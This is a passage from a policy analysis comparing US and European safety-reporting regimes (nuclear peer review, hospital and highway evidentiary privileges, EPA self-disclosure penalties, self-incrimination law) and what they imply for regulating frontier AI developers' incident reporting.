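The NRC justifies the cuts by citing the industry's improved performance, new technology, a 2024 law and a presidential order. Performance has improved by several measures, with INPO reporting far fewer unplanned shutdowns and more reliable safety systems. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) attributes the improvement to the utilities, INPO and a strong, independent NRC. Every US plant has had both kinds of oversight, so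 nobody can tell from the US record how much each contributed, or how well plants would have performed with less inspection.

Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster and more efficient regulation but warns against damaging public confidence in the NRC's independence. With fewer inspections of its own, the NRC will also depend more on data that operators submit, which is risky because Davis-Besse showed how misleading an operator's account can be. The 24-month review will need to look for faults that the shorter inspections missed, as well as count recorded findings.

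### Which conditions hold for AI

A frontier AI body similar to INPO would also serve an industry with few firms. A few developers could fund it, and their chief executives could meet in one room. But foreign developers might not join, and an accident caused by one of their models could still harm people in the US.

Nuclear operators share liability for accidents, but no law makes one AI developer pay for another's, and a developer might even gain customers from a rival's disgrace. Developers do have some of the nuclear operators' political interest in one another's safety, because a disaster caused by one company's model might lead to restrictions on all of them. Congress could also give each developer a financial reason to want the others inspected by creating a compulsory insurance pool like the one under the Price-Anderson Act.

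Competition would make peer review harder in AI than in nuclear power. When utilities founded INPO, most had local monopolies and lost little by lending engineers to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn valuable secrets. Permanent staff could do the evaluations instead, but they might know less about the latest methods. Nuclear operators also have a direct financial motive for reliability that AI developers may lack, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

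The largest gap is the lack of a strong public regulator for AI. The NRC licenses every reactor, has inspectors at each plant and can order a shutdown. US regulators have no comparable statutory licence for frontier models and no inspectors stationed at developers. INPO is also open to pressure from the firms it judges, because they govern it. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, an older account, its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. The NRC limits the potential harm, because a plant that persuades INPO to be lenient still faces federal inspectors.

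The NRC was four years old when the utilities founded INPO, and it already had the power to close a plant. That order matters for current plans for an AI industry body. If AI developers set up a private evaluator before a comparable regulator exists, the evaluator could find problems like those at Peach Bottom and warn the company for years, but engineers whom management ignored would have no such regulator to call.

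## Statutory privileges for safety data: US hospitals, highways and airlines

INPO's members agree to keep its evaluations out of litigation, but their agreement does not bind a court as a statute can. Congress has created evidentiary privileges for some hospital safety reports and for surveys of dangerous roads, but not for the safety reports that airline employees file with their employers. These privileges mainly address the fear of being sued by someone who was hurt.

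The hospital privilege grew out of *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body. The report estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in US hospitals, and attributed them more to faulty systems than to reckless individuals. Hospitals learn little about near misses from malpractice suits, which deal with carelessness that has already injured someone. Congress drew on aviation's example when it passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005. Under the act, hospitals can choose to send safety information to a *patient safety organisation*, which pools it with data from other hospitals and sends back advice. The organisation must have contracts with more than one health care provider and cannot be a health insurer.

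### From the ward to a patient safety organisation

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds but recovers. The nurse records the dose in the patient's chart and fills in an incident form that state law requires. The nurse then writes a longer account for the patient safety organisation, explaining that the two strengths of the drug came in nearly identical vials and that the ward was short-staffed.

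The longer account can qualify as *patient safety work product*, the Act's term for privileged material. Under the usual route in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–22*, the hospital must prepare the account for a patient safety organisation and report it to that organisation, and the account must be able to improve care.

| Step | Privileged? | Who may see the document |
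|---|---|---|
| Nurse updates the chart | No | The patient, courts and regulators, under ordinary rules |
| Nurse completes the required incident form | No | Regulators, and the patient's lawyers if state law allows |
| Nurse enters the longer account in the hospital's protected system | Yes, once the hospital documents that it collected the account there | People working on patient safety |
| Hospital takes the account out before reporting it | No longer | Anyone entitled to see other hospital records |
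| Hospital reports the account | Yes | The patient safety organisation as well |
| Organisation releases a version that identifies nobody | Not that version | Other hospitals, researchers and the public |

While the account is privileged, the patient's lawyers cannot demand it, a regulator or licensing board cannot use it against the hospital or the nurse, and a journalist cannot get it through a public-records request. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an identifiable version in breach of the Act faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

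A criminal court can still use the account if a judge reads it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The hospital can also release the account if every provider identified in it agrees. It may show the account to its accreditor, to the Food and Drug Administration if a regulated product is involved, to approved researchers, or to the police if they need it to investigate a crime. In general the account stays privileged after the hospital shares it, so a plaintiff cannot get it from the accreditor instead.

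The nurse has less protection against discipline by an employer than a Danish air traffic controller has. The hospital may not punish the nurse for reporting in good faith, but the Act does not stop it from using other evidence to discipline the nurse for the overdose. The privilege covers the written account but not the event, so the nurse and any other witnesses can still be called to testify.

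### The boundary with required records

Congress left charts and legally required reports outside the privilege because it wanted hospitals to produce new information without taking existing information away from patients and regulators. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in its guidance on the Act, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), that whether a document is privileged depends on why the hospital prepared it. A staff rota is an ordinary record, but a list of who was on the ward during an overdose can be privileged if the hospital compiled it only so that a patient safety organisation could study staffing.

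The principle is hard to apply when one form serves both purposes. Luvetta Goff died after back surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in 2011. Her estate sued three surgeons and asked for a report a surgical nurse had written on the day of the operation. Kentucky requires hospitals to keep incident reports, but this hospital wrote them all in a web system provided by its patient safety organisation, which received them automatically every 45 days. The surgeons argued that the nurse's report was therefore privileged.

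In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), three of the six Kentucky Supreme Court judges reasoned that a hospital could not make state-required information privileged under federal law by storing it only in the protected system. They told the trial judge to read the report in private and release whatever an incident report would normally contain. A fourth judge agreed with the result but not the reasoning.

The two dissenters accepted that the estate was entitled to a state-required report. They objected to a judge searching the protected system for it, because a judge has no medical training and hospitals that expected such searches would be less candid. They thought a court could order the hospital to write the report if it had failed to do so. The surgeons then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that Congress had made the information privileged regardless of contrary state law (Thro,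 Butler and colleagues, 2015, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The Court declined.

The dissenters were right that searches could discourage candour, but their remedy relies on a report written three years later, during a lawsuit, which is a poor substitute for one written the same day.

HHS agreed with the three judges that the privilege does not cover required records. In its 2016 guidance, it described two ways some hospitals and other providers seemed to be abusing the Act. Some kept required records only in the protected system and refused to hand them over. Others put a copy in the protected system, destroyed the original and claimed the copy was privileged. HHS decided that a copy made for analysis is privileged only while the hospital keeps the required original elsewhere, and acknowledged that this departed from its earlier position on lost originals. It also conceded that some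 state rules are too vague for a hospital to know what it must record, and urged regulators to be specific. Medical Economics reported that organisations representing providers disagreed about how to read the guidance.

The Supreme Court of Kentucky returned to the question later that year in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*. It noted that *Tibbs* was not binding because no majority had agreed on the reasons. It settled on a compromise that lets a judge search the protected system only if the hospital has not met its state reporting duties. This gives hospitals a reason to file the required report promptly, since doing so keeps courts out of the protected system.

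In 2004 Florida voters added Amendment 7 to the state constitution, giving patients access to records of any "adverse medical incident", including errors that could have caused injury but did not. After Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury at a Jacksonville hospital, her brother sued on her behalf and asked for records of incidents involving other patients as well as her. The hospital handed over two internal reports about Charles and the reports it had to file with the state, but withheld its other internal reports as privileged.

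An appeals court sided with the hospital, reasoning that the reports met the federal definition because they were in the protected system awaiting submission and existed nowhere else, and that federal law overrode Amendment 7. The Supreme Court of Florida reversed this decision in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017). It held that state law already required hospitals to create and keep such reports, and that a hospital should not be able to decide what a plaintiff may see by choosing where to file it. The two dissenters objected only to deciding the case after the parties had settled. In October 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

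The American Medical Association opposed the ruling. In the association's report on the case, *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, Parks warned that losing the protection can stifle sharing. The Florida court's point about filing is persuasive, because a privilege that depends on where a document is filed encourages hospitals to move everything into the protected system. Its reliance on Amendment 7 is harder to defend, because the federal Act overrides contrary state law. If a state could remove the privilege simply by granting patients a right to see the documents, the Act would give hospitals little protection.

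### Facts and analysis

When a document is clearly inside the protected system, a court still has to decide whether the privilege covers the facts in it or only the author's analysis of them. In the Goff case, a lower court limited the privilege to "self-examining analysis", but the state's highest court found no such limit in the Act.

The question came up again after Marietta Jones fell and broke her hip on the way to the bathroom at a hospital in Paducah, Kentucky, in 2022. Because of her illness, she could not remember the fall, and her chart had no record of where or how it happened. The hospital had an eight-page incident report from the same day and a 40-page *root cause analysis*, a study of why the fall occurred and how to prevent another. The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce the incident report and the factual parts of the analysis.

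In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), the Supreme Court of Kentucky allowed Jones to obtain only the incident report. The state requires hospitals to track incidents, so that report was an ordinary record. The whole root cause analysis was privileged because the Act protects entire documents and makes no exception for facts. The court added that Jones could still get the facts from other documents, written questions and testimony.

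Separating whole documents is easier than separating sentences, and it lets investigators write without wondering which passages a judge might release. But it works only if somebody has recorded the facts elsewhere. Suppose investigators looking into a patient's fall found that a bed alarm had been switched off weeks earlier. A report written on the day of the fall would not mention the alarm, and a patient who did not know about it would have no reason to ask.

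### How much harm hospitals record

The Act was meant to help hospitals learn about more of their errors. The HHS inspector general has twice checked how much patient harm hospitals record. Each time, it identified harm to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, and then checked whether the hospital had recorded it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that hospitals had missed 86 percent of harm events in the first study, published in 2012. In the latest, published in July 2025, they had missed 49 percent of the 299 harm events identified among 770 patients discharged in October 2018.

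The improvement may not be due to the Act, even though the patients in the first study left hospital in October 2008, a month before HHS published the rules that put the Act into effect. The first study looked at incident reporting systems, whereas the second also counted events captured by "other surveillance systems", so some of the apparent gain may come from counting more systems. Hospitals also changed in many other ways over the decade, and national totals cannot isolate the effect of one law.

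Privilege can probably close only part of the remaining gap. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that staff often did not regard the missed events as harm, or said it was not standard practice to record them, because their hospitals defined harm narrowly. A nurse who does not think of a bedsore as a reportable event will not report it, even if the report would be privileged. Fear of lawsuits may matter more than these answers imply, though, because staff might be reluctant to admit it to a federal investigator.

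The Act protects a hospital's analysis of an error but does not require the hospital to do one. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and made improvements after even fewer. The inspector general therefore recommended that government surveyors prioritize holding hospitals accountable for harm. The agency that runs Medicare neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which was closed in November 2025 without action.

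Compulsory reporting would not have filled the gap either. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report only 15 of 94 captured harm events to an outside body, according to *Hospital ‘harm events’ slip through the cracks, HHS OIG finds* (Early, 2025). Even a clear duty to report does not guarantee that facilities will do so. A September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43 percent of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay.

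Leadership can affect candour even where the law is the same. Amy Edmondson, an American organisational researcher, studied medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors, but they had more detected errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error figures, then observed the units and interviewed staff. Nurses tended to talk openly about mistakes in the units with high figures and were more likely to fear blame in those with low figures. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report mistakes, rather than making more of them.

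Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. But the independent observations make her explanation more convincing than the correlation alone would. Units in the same hospital were subject to the same malpractice law, so something more local must explain the differences between them. Even with a strong statutory privilege, a hospital may receive few error reports if a head nurse is punitive.

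### The highway privilege and data that would not otherwise exist

Highway agencies similarly feared lawsuits. A federal programme pays states and counties to improve dangerous stretches of road, and to qualify they must survey all their public roads and list the hazards. By 1976 states were objecting that the surveys would help people sue them over places they had not yet repaired. The Department of Transportation warned in 1983 that the states' reluctance was undermining the programme, and in 1987 Congress barred the use of the surveys as evidence in lawsuits over accidents at the places they covered. Some courts still let plaintiffs obtain the documents before trial, until Congress barred that too in 1991. Some courts also protected only documents an agency had written itself, until Congress extended the privilege in 1995 to data an agency had "collected" from others.

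Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a crash at a junction in Pierce County, Washington, in July 1996. The county had applied for money to improve the junction, been turned down, and applied again that April. The second application was approved three weeks after her death. When her husband's lawyers asked for the junction's accident records, the county refused to release them.

In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the privilege but read it narrowly. The county had argued that once its public works department obtained a copy of a sheriff's accident report for the safety programme, the sheriff's own copy became privileged too. The Court held that only the department's copy was privileged, so lawyers could still get the report from the sheriff, who had made it for law enforcement.

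The Court saw no sign that Congress had meant to leave plaintiffs worse off than if the programme had never existed, and this was one reason it read the statute narrowly. The same reasoning suggests a general defence of safety privileges, which is that plaintiffs lose little from them because the data would not otherwise exist.

The highway programme's history is evidence against the general version. Agencies had to survey their roads for years before 1987 without any privilege, and the government complained that they were not forthcoming or thorough enough, not that they had produced nothing. The 1987 privilege left plaintiffs no worse off than if the programme had never existed, but they lost the use they had had the year before of whatever the surveys already contained.

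Suppose counties would write 70 hazard assessments a year without a privilege and 100 with one. The privilege would deny plaintiffs access to the 70 assessments that counties would have written anyway. Plaintiffs would lose nothing from the secrecy of the other 30, which would not exist without the privilege. If those 30 lead to repairs that prevent deaths, the privilege may well be worth having, but it would still leave plaintiffs worse off.

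The loss can be serious even when the underlying facts are available elsewhere. A sheriff's reports show how many crashes happened at a junction, but the county's funding application can show that officials knew it was dangerous and how urgently they wanted to fix it, which may matter more in a negligence case.

A privilege can also change which records are kept outside it. The University of Kentucky Hospital moved all its incident reports into the protected system instead of adding a protected report alongside them. If a court had accepted this, the privilege would have hidden information that hospitals had been recording long before 2005. The claim that plaintiffs lose little therefore holds only if a rule requires ordinary records to continue and someone enforces it.

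The Court also had no evidence that the privilege had made surveys more candid. It asked only whether Congress could reasonably believe that it would, which is enough to make the law constitutional but does not show that it works. The appeals court in the *Critical Mass* case likewise relied on common sense about how people who volunteer information would behave.

The argument for a privilege is weakest for records that a frontier developer would keep anyway. A developer needs logs of its coding agent's actions to repair the agent, so a privilege for those logs would take away evidence without producing much new information. A developer is more likely to need protection to write a frank account of why its safeguards failed and share it with competitors.

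### The Lexington air crash

No comparable statute protects airline employees' reports. In August 2006 the crew of Comair Flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. Lawyers for the victims' families asked Comair for safety reports that its employees had filed under ASAP, the programme that airlines run jointly with the FAA.

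Comair argued that the reports were privileged, because pilots would stop making them if they could end up in court. A federal court in Kentucky rejected this argument in 2008, in *In re Air Crash at Lexington*. Federal law restricts what the FAA may disclose when airlines volunteer safety information, but the court found that it does not stop a plaintiff from getting the same information from the airline. The court also declined to create a privilege that Congress had not. In 1997, however, a federal judge in Florida had recognised a limited privilege for similar reports in litigation over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. An airline therefore cannot tell its pilots in advance whether their reports will stay out of court.

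The Lexington ruling shows a limit of public-records exemptions. Even if a regulator kept a frontier developer's near-miss reports confidential, someone suing the developer could still demand the developer's own copies. A state legislature could solve only part of this problem by creating a privilege, because federal courts apply state privileges to claims under state law but generally not to claims under federal law.

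## Reduced penalties for self-reporting: US environmental law and the economics of deterrence

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces US federal pollution law, opposes evidentiary privileges for companies' environmental audits. Instead, it reduces penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and fixes, but it can still act on what the company tells it. These terms, usually called the *audit policy*, date from EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995).

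### The audit policy

Suppose an internal audit finds that a factory has been running without legally required pollution-control equipment, which has saved the company $600,000. EPA's penalty has two parts. The *economic benefit* part takes back the $600,000. The *gravity-based* part punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. If the full penalty is $10 million, the gravity-based part is $9.4 million.

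Under the revised policy, EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the agency waives the whole gravity-based part if nine conditions hold:

1. The company found the violation through an audit or a systematic compliance programme.
2. It was not carrying out monitoring that a law, permit or court order required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days of the date when anyone working for it had good reason to suspect a violation.
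4. It did so before an investigation began, before a whistleblower or anyone else complained, and before EPA was about to discover the violation.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and remedied any harm.
6. It agreed in writing to prevent a recurrence.
7. No closely related violation had occurred at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five.
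8. The violation caused no serious harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
9. The company cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75 percent cut in the gravity-based part of the penalty. In both cases EPA will generally not recommend criminal charges against the company, though it gives individual employees no such assurance. The company loses this assurance if senior managers knew about the violation or if the company tended to conceal or condone violations.

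EPA can still charge a company for the economic benefit it gained from breaking the law, though the agency may waive a trivial amount. EPA compares this charge to interest on late taxes, and argues that without the charge, companies that obeyed the law on time would lose out to competitors that did not.

Under these terms, Southwest Airlines would probably have had to pay a penalty for its missed inspections, because an FAA inspector was about to examine its records and the airline did not stop the violation. Unlike the FAA, the EPA publishes its agreements with companies, including the deadline for compliance.

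By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. EPA still offered the full waiver in January 2021, along with separate terms for companies that had recently bought a site.

### State privileges and immunities

Many states went further. By the end of 1996, at least 18 had created an evidentiary privilege for environmental audits (Arlen and Kraakman, *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, 1997). These laws generally kept the audit report out of civil, criminal and administrative cases if the company had promptly reported and fixed what it found. Some also covered photographs and field notes made for the audit. Some states added immunity from penalties, which in its fullest form would let the factory's owner keep the $600,000.

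EPA objected that an audit report may contain information about what caused a violation, how much harm it did and how to prevent another, and that people harmed by the pollution have a right to this information. It also said immunity stopped states from imposing penalties that federal law required. EPA reserved the right to bring its own cases in these states, and federal courts had refused to recognise an audit privilege in government investigations. A state could therefore offer companies less certainty than its statute suggested.

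### How large a discount should be

A company might have less reason to obey the law if it can confess later and pay a smaller penalty. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) showed that a regulator can avoid most of this problem by choosing the right discount.

A company that doesn't report a violation expects to pay *p* × *s*, where *p* is the probability that the regulator catches it and *s* is the fine. If the regulator charges slightly less than that to a company that reports, the company will report, and breaking the law will cost almost as much as before. For example, if *p* = 0.1 and *s* = $10 million, a company that stays silent pays $1 million on average. A charge of $950,000 for reporting makes reporting cheaper and lowers the expected cost of the violation by only 5 percent. The regulator saves the expense of catching companies that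 report, and those companies pay a known amount instead of risking a larger fine.

The table shows the factory's case under several possible charges, assuming a 10 percent chance that EPA would catch it. The last column is the $600,000 the company saved minus the cost of its cheaper choice.

| Terms for a company that reports | Charge | Cheaper choice | Average profit from the violation |
|---|---:|---|---:|
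| No discount | $10 million | Stay silent | –$400,000 |
| EPA's 75 percent cut | $2.95 million | Stay silent | –$400,000 |
| Slightly under *p* × *s* | $950,000 | Report | –$350,000 |
| EPA's full waiver | $600,000 | Report | $0 |
| Full immunity | $0 | Report | $600,000 |

The 75 percent cut would be too small to get the factory to report, because it would work only if the chance of getting caught were above 29.5 percent. Arlen and Kraakman found the same weakness in the federal sentencing guidelines for companies, under which a large company might halve its fine by reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility. That discount makes reporting worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is at least 50 percent.

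Full immunity gets companies to report violations but destroys deterrence, because a company can profit by breaking the law and then confessing. Under EPA's full waiver, the company loses that profit but pays no further penalty. Some deterrence remains because the company cannot be sure of meeting all nine conditions and cannot get the waiver again for a similar violation at the same site within three years. But a company may pay nothing for an accidental violation that saved it no money, which weakens its reason to prevent accidents.

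### Why liability can punish monitoring

Kaplow and Shavell's calculation assumes that the company already knows about its violation. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, asked whether the company would look for violations at all.

Monitoring lowers a company's expected fines by reducing violations, because employees know they are more likely to get caught. But it also raises expected fines, because it produces records that prosecutors can demand, which makes the government more likely to learn about the violations that still occur. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of Princeton Newport, an investment firm whose own documents and taped telephone calls became evidence against it.

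Suppose a frontier developer has ten incidents a year, each punishable by a fine of one unit. Without close monitoring, each incident has a 0.2 chance of leading to a fine, so the developer expects to pay 2 units a year. Close monitoring cuts the number of incidents to six, but the resulting logs and reports raise the chance of a fine to 0.8, so expected fines rise to 4.8 units. The developer is then worse off even if the monitoring is free.

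Higher fines make the problem worse. If the regulator doubles them, the developer expects to pay 4 units without monitoring and 9.6 with it. In this example, monitoring reduces expected fines only if the chance that each incident leads to a fine stays below one in three.

This is the incentive to look less, and it affects even a developer that reports everything it finds.

### Three ways to make monitoring worthwhile

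A regulator could respond with a use restriction, a smaller fine for developers that monitor, or a penalty for those that do not.

| Developer's situation | Incidents | Chance of a fine | Fine per incident | Expected total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitoring | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Monitoring, with no protection | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Monitoring, with a use restriction | 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
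| Monitoring, with a smaller fine | 6 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| No monitoring, with an added penalty | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | More than 4.8 |

A perfect use restriction returns the chance of a fine to 0.2. Monitoring then saves the developer 0.8 units, so it will monitor if doing so costs less than that. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that such a restriction can work, because they find it hard to believe that a company would hand over evidence and trust officials to ignore what they had learned, including that a violation had occurred. If officials learned from a report where to look and the chance of a fine rose to 0.4, the developer would expect to pay 2.4 units and would again be better off without monitoring. The FAA reduced this risk by having NASA receive pilots' reports.

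Cutting the fine to a quarter gives the developer the same incentive as a privilege would, and lets the regulator use every record. This is a large advantage, because a privilege also protects the employee who committed the violation and makes the government spend money rediscovering what the company already knows. However, the regulator has to estimate how much monitoring raises the chance of detection. A developer that finds an incident may also still not report it, because silence may be cheaper even with the smaller fine.

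The penalty for not monitoring does not change the fines for incidents. In the example, it has to exceed 2.8 units (the difference between 4.8 and 2) plus the cost of monitoring. If the regulator would discover the failure to monitor only half the time, the penalty has to be twice as large.

Arlen and Kraakman favour a version of this that they call *composite liability*. A company that monitors, investigates and reports properly still pays for each violation that comes to light. The fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that on average the company pays for the harm it causes. A company that neglects these duties pays much more. The larger penalty also gives employees a reason to believe that the company will check on them. A brokerage might announce that it reviews recorded calls but not do it, since reviewing them costs money and may reveal violations it will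 have to pay for. Employees know this, and they are more likely to believe the announcement if the brokerage faces a penalty for not reviewing the calls.

The main drawback is that somebody has to decide how much monitoring is enough. Arlen and Kraakman think courts can often do this, and that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring. Some duties are easier to check than others. For example, an inspector can confirm that a developer kept its agents' logs, but will find it harder to tell whether anyone read them carefully.

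### Measuring the loss of enforceability

A regulator can use the same figures to measure how much enforceability it gives up by protecting data, that is, how much less likely an incident is to lead to a sanction. This depends on what the developer would have done without protection.

If the developer would not have monitored without the use restriction, the regulator's chance of being able to punish an incident is 0.2 with or without it, and the restriction prevents four incidents. If the developer would have monitored anyway, the restriction lowers that chance by three-quarters, from 0.8 to 0.2, and prevents no incidents. The highway privilege had a similar drawback for surveys that counties would have carried out without it.

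Now suppose there are ten developers, and four would monitor without protection. If a use restriction persuades the other six to monitor, total incidents fall from 84 to 60, and expected sanctions fall from 31.2 to 12. Of the 19.2 sanctions that disappear, 4.8 would have been for incidents that no longer happen. The lost enforceability is the other 14.4, which would have fallen on the four developers that were already monitoring.

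Whether 24 fewer incidents justify that loss depends on how serious the incidents are and on whether the four developers become less careful, since each incident now costs them a quarter as much on average. A penalty for not monitoring could also bring the number of incidents to 60, with no loss of enforceability, provided the regulator can detect when developers fail to monitor.

### When companies report themselves

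All these calculations assume that a company that stays silent might get caught. In *Coerced Confessions*, a study using data on the audit policy, Toffel and Short (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or included them in a programme that threatened closer scrutiny. In one such programme, EPA wrote to small steel mills inviting them to disclose violations before it and the states increased inspections.

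Another analysis of the audit policy found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased its use, so the effect may depend on which companies and violations researchers examine. But in a 1995 survey cited by EPA, more than 90 percent of companies that carried out audits said that one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. More than half said they would audit more in return for lower penalties.

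Two further studies looked at what happened after companies reported. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, counted nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003, and used Clean Air Act enforcement records to track what regulators and facilities did next. Regulators then scrutinised the facilities less, especially those with good past records, and the facilities' compliance records improved. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that environmental performance improved too, and concluded that the companies had deserved the lighter enforcement.

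The better compliance records may partly reflect less frequent inspections, which give inspectors fewer chances to find violations, and greater leniency towards companies that have confessed. The improvement in environmental performance is harder to explain this way, but companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been planning to improve. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that self-reporting identifies companies that will comply than that reduced penalties cause companies to comply.

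There is also less evidence about serious violations. Some companies disclosed illegal shipments of hazardous waste or missing pollution controls, but economists found that disclosures were more likely to involve reporting failures than emissions. By 2000 EPA had never refused a discount because a violation had caused serious harm or might have put people in imminent danger. The policy may have worked well for paperwork violations, but that would not be evidence that companies would report violations that could ruin them.

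Inspecting companies less often as a reward for self-reporting can also undermine their incentive to report. If the chance of catching the factory fell from 10 to 5 percent, staying silent would cost the company $500,000 on average, so it would no longer pay $950,000 to confess. Regulators may be tempted to cut inspections anyway, because money is short. Toffel and Short cite a 1999 EPA finding that about half of US states lacked the resources to carry out the inspections they had committed to.

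Other research also suggests that voluntary programmes need to be backed by inspections. The studies Toffel and Short review found very little effect from programmes that merely encouraged companies to go beyond the law or that were run by industry associations. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's finding that companies that promised to police themselves complied better only under certain conditions, some of which regulators can influence. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that the law can deter misconduct through social condemnation as well as penalties, but that both require governments to detect misconduct reliably.

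### Where the assumptions fail for AI

If only a frontier developer's own logs record an incident, the chance that a regulator will detect it may be close to zero. With a 1 percent chance of detection and a $10 million fine, a developer that stays silent would pay $100,000 on average, so the penalty for a self-reported incident would have to be lower than that to encourage reporting. The regulator could restore the original deterrent by raising the fine to $100 million, but very large fines may exceed what a company can pay. A study cited by Arlen and Kraakman found that more than a third of the organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they did. Raising the chance of detection, through inspections or protected reports from employees, would be more reliable.

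Costs that the regulator does not control can also outweigh its discount on penalties. A developer that expects silence to cost $1 million, and a report to cost $3 million in private claims and lost customers, will stay silent even if the regulator offers full immunity. Many near misses also break no law, so a safe harbour from penalties gives developers no reason to report them.

Monitoring an AI system also prevents incidents in a different way from monitoring employees. In Arlen's model, employees behave better because they fear punishment, whereas a developer that monitors a coding agent reduces incidents mainly by repairing the agent or its safeguards. The developer would keep many of the logs for this purpose anyway, so restricting their use in enforcement would make rules much harder to enforce and prevent few incidents. The case for protection is stronger for tests with little commercial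 value, such as a search for rare behaviour that customers would never notice.

Rablen and Samuel model markets with only a few firms, and frontier AI is such a market. In their model, if the regulator controls only the fine and the chance of an audit, introducing self-reporting can raise or lower compliance, depending on how strongly the firms compete.

EPA gives no penalty discount for violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring. If an AI law required developers to log and review their agents' actions, the same condition would deny them a discount for anything they found that way. An AI regulator could drop the condition, or keep it so that the discount covered only problems developers found through tests the law did not require.

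## Compelled reports and self-incrimination: data breach and cyber incident laws

A company that could earn EPA's discount can still decide that it would pay less by staying silent. Data breach and cyber incident laws remove that choice by requiring a report, often within 72 hours. A government that compels a report and then punishes the company for its contents comes close to forcing a confession, which many legal systems forbid. But courts have given companies little protection against self-incrimination, so the legislature usually decides how far a compelled report can be used against the company that files it.

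### Who may refuse to answer

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to compel anyone "in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), a tobacco antitrust case, the Supreme Court held that a corporation cannot claim this privilege. It reasoned that a state that charters a company keeps the right to check how the company uses its powers.

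*Braswell v. United States* (1988) extended this to people who hold a company's records. Randy Braswell, the president and only shareholder of two companies, argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. The Court ruled 5–4 that he had to hand them over, because he held them on the companies' behalf. Prosecutors could use the contents of the records against him but could not tell the jury that he had supplied them.

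Individuals do have the privilege, but it seldom excuses them from a duty to report. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Court held that the privilege did not cover records required for a regulatory purpose, so a fruit wholesaler had to produce the sales records that wartime price controls made him keep. The Court made an exception in 1968 for a gambler who had refused to register for a gambling tax, because registering was close to admitting a crime.

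*California v. Byers* (1971) concerned a driver accused of leaving the scene of an accident without giving his name. California's highest court had upheld the duty to stop but added a use restriction, which barred prosecutors from using what drivers disclosed. The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Constitution did not require the restriction. Four justices saw no substantial risk of self-incrimination in giving a name and address under a law that applied to every driver. Justice Harlan cast the fifth vote. He thought the risk was real, but also that a use restriction would make dangerous driving too hard to prosecute.

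European courts give companies slightly more protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem* (1989), the European Commission was investigating a French chemicals company over a plastics cartel. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could demand documents and factual answers, however damaging, but could not make the company admit the infringement. It could ask who had attended a meeting, for example, but not whether they had met to fix prices.

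Individuals in Europe have a stronger right against self-incrimination. Government inspectors legally compelled Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors then read his answers to the jury. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this made his trial unfair. It added that the right does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as papers seized under a warrant. In a later case, Italy's financial markets regulator fined a man €50,000, partly for declining to answer questions about suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice held in *DB v Consob* (2021) that individuals may stay silent if their answers could expose them to criminal penalties, or to administrative penalties severe enough to count as criminal. It did not extend this right to companies.

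### Engineers and executives

The duty to report a breach usually falls on the company, but an engineer has to write the report and an executive may have to sign it. In the United States, neither can stop the company from handing it over. An engineer may refuse to answer a prosecutor's questions, but the Fifth Amendment generally does not protect the contents of a report written earlier as part of the job. It also does not stop a private employer from dismissing an engineer who refuses to write one.

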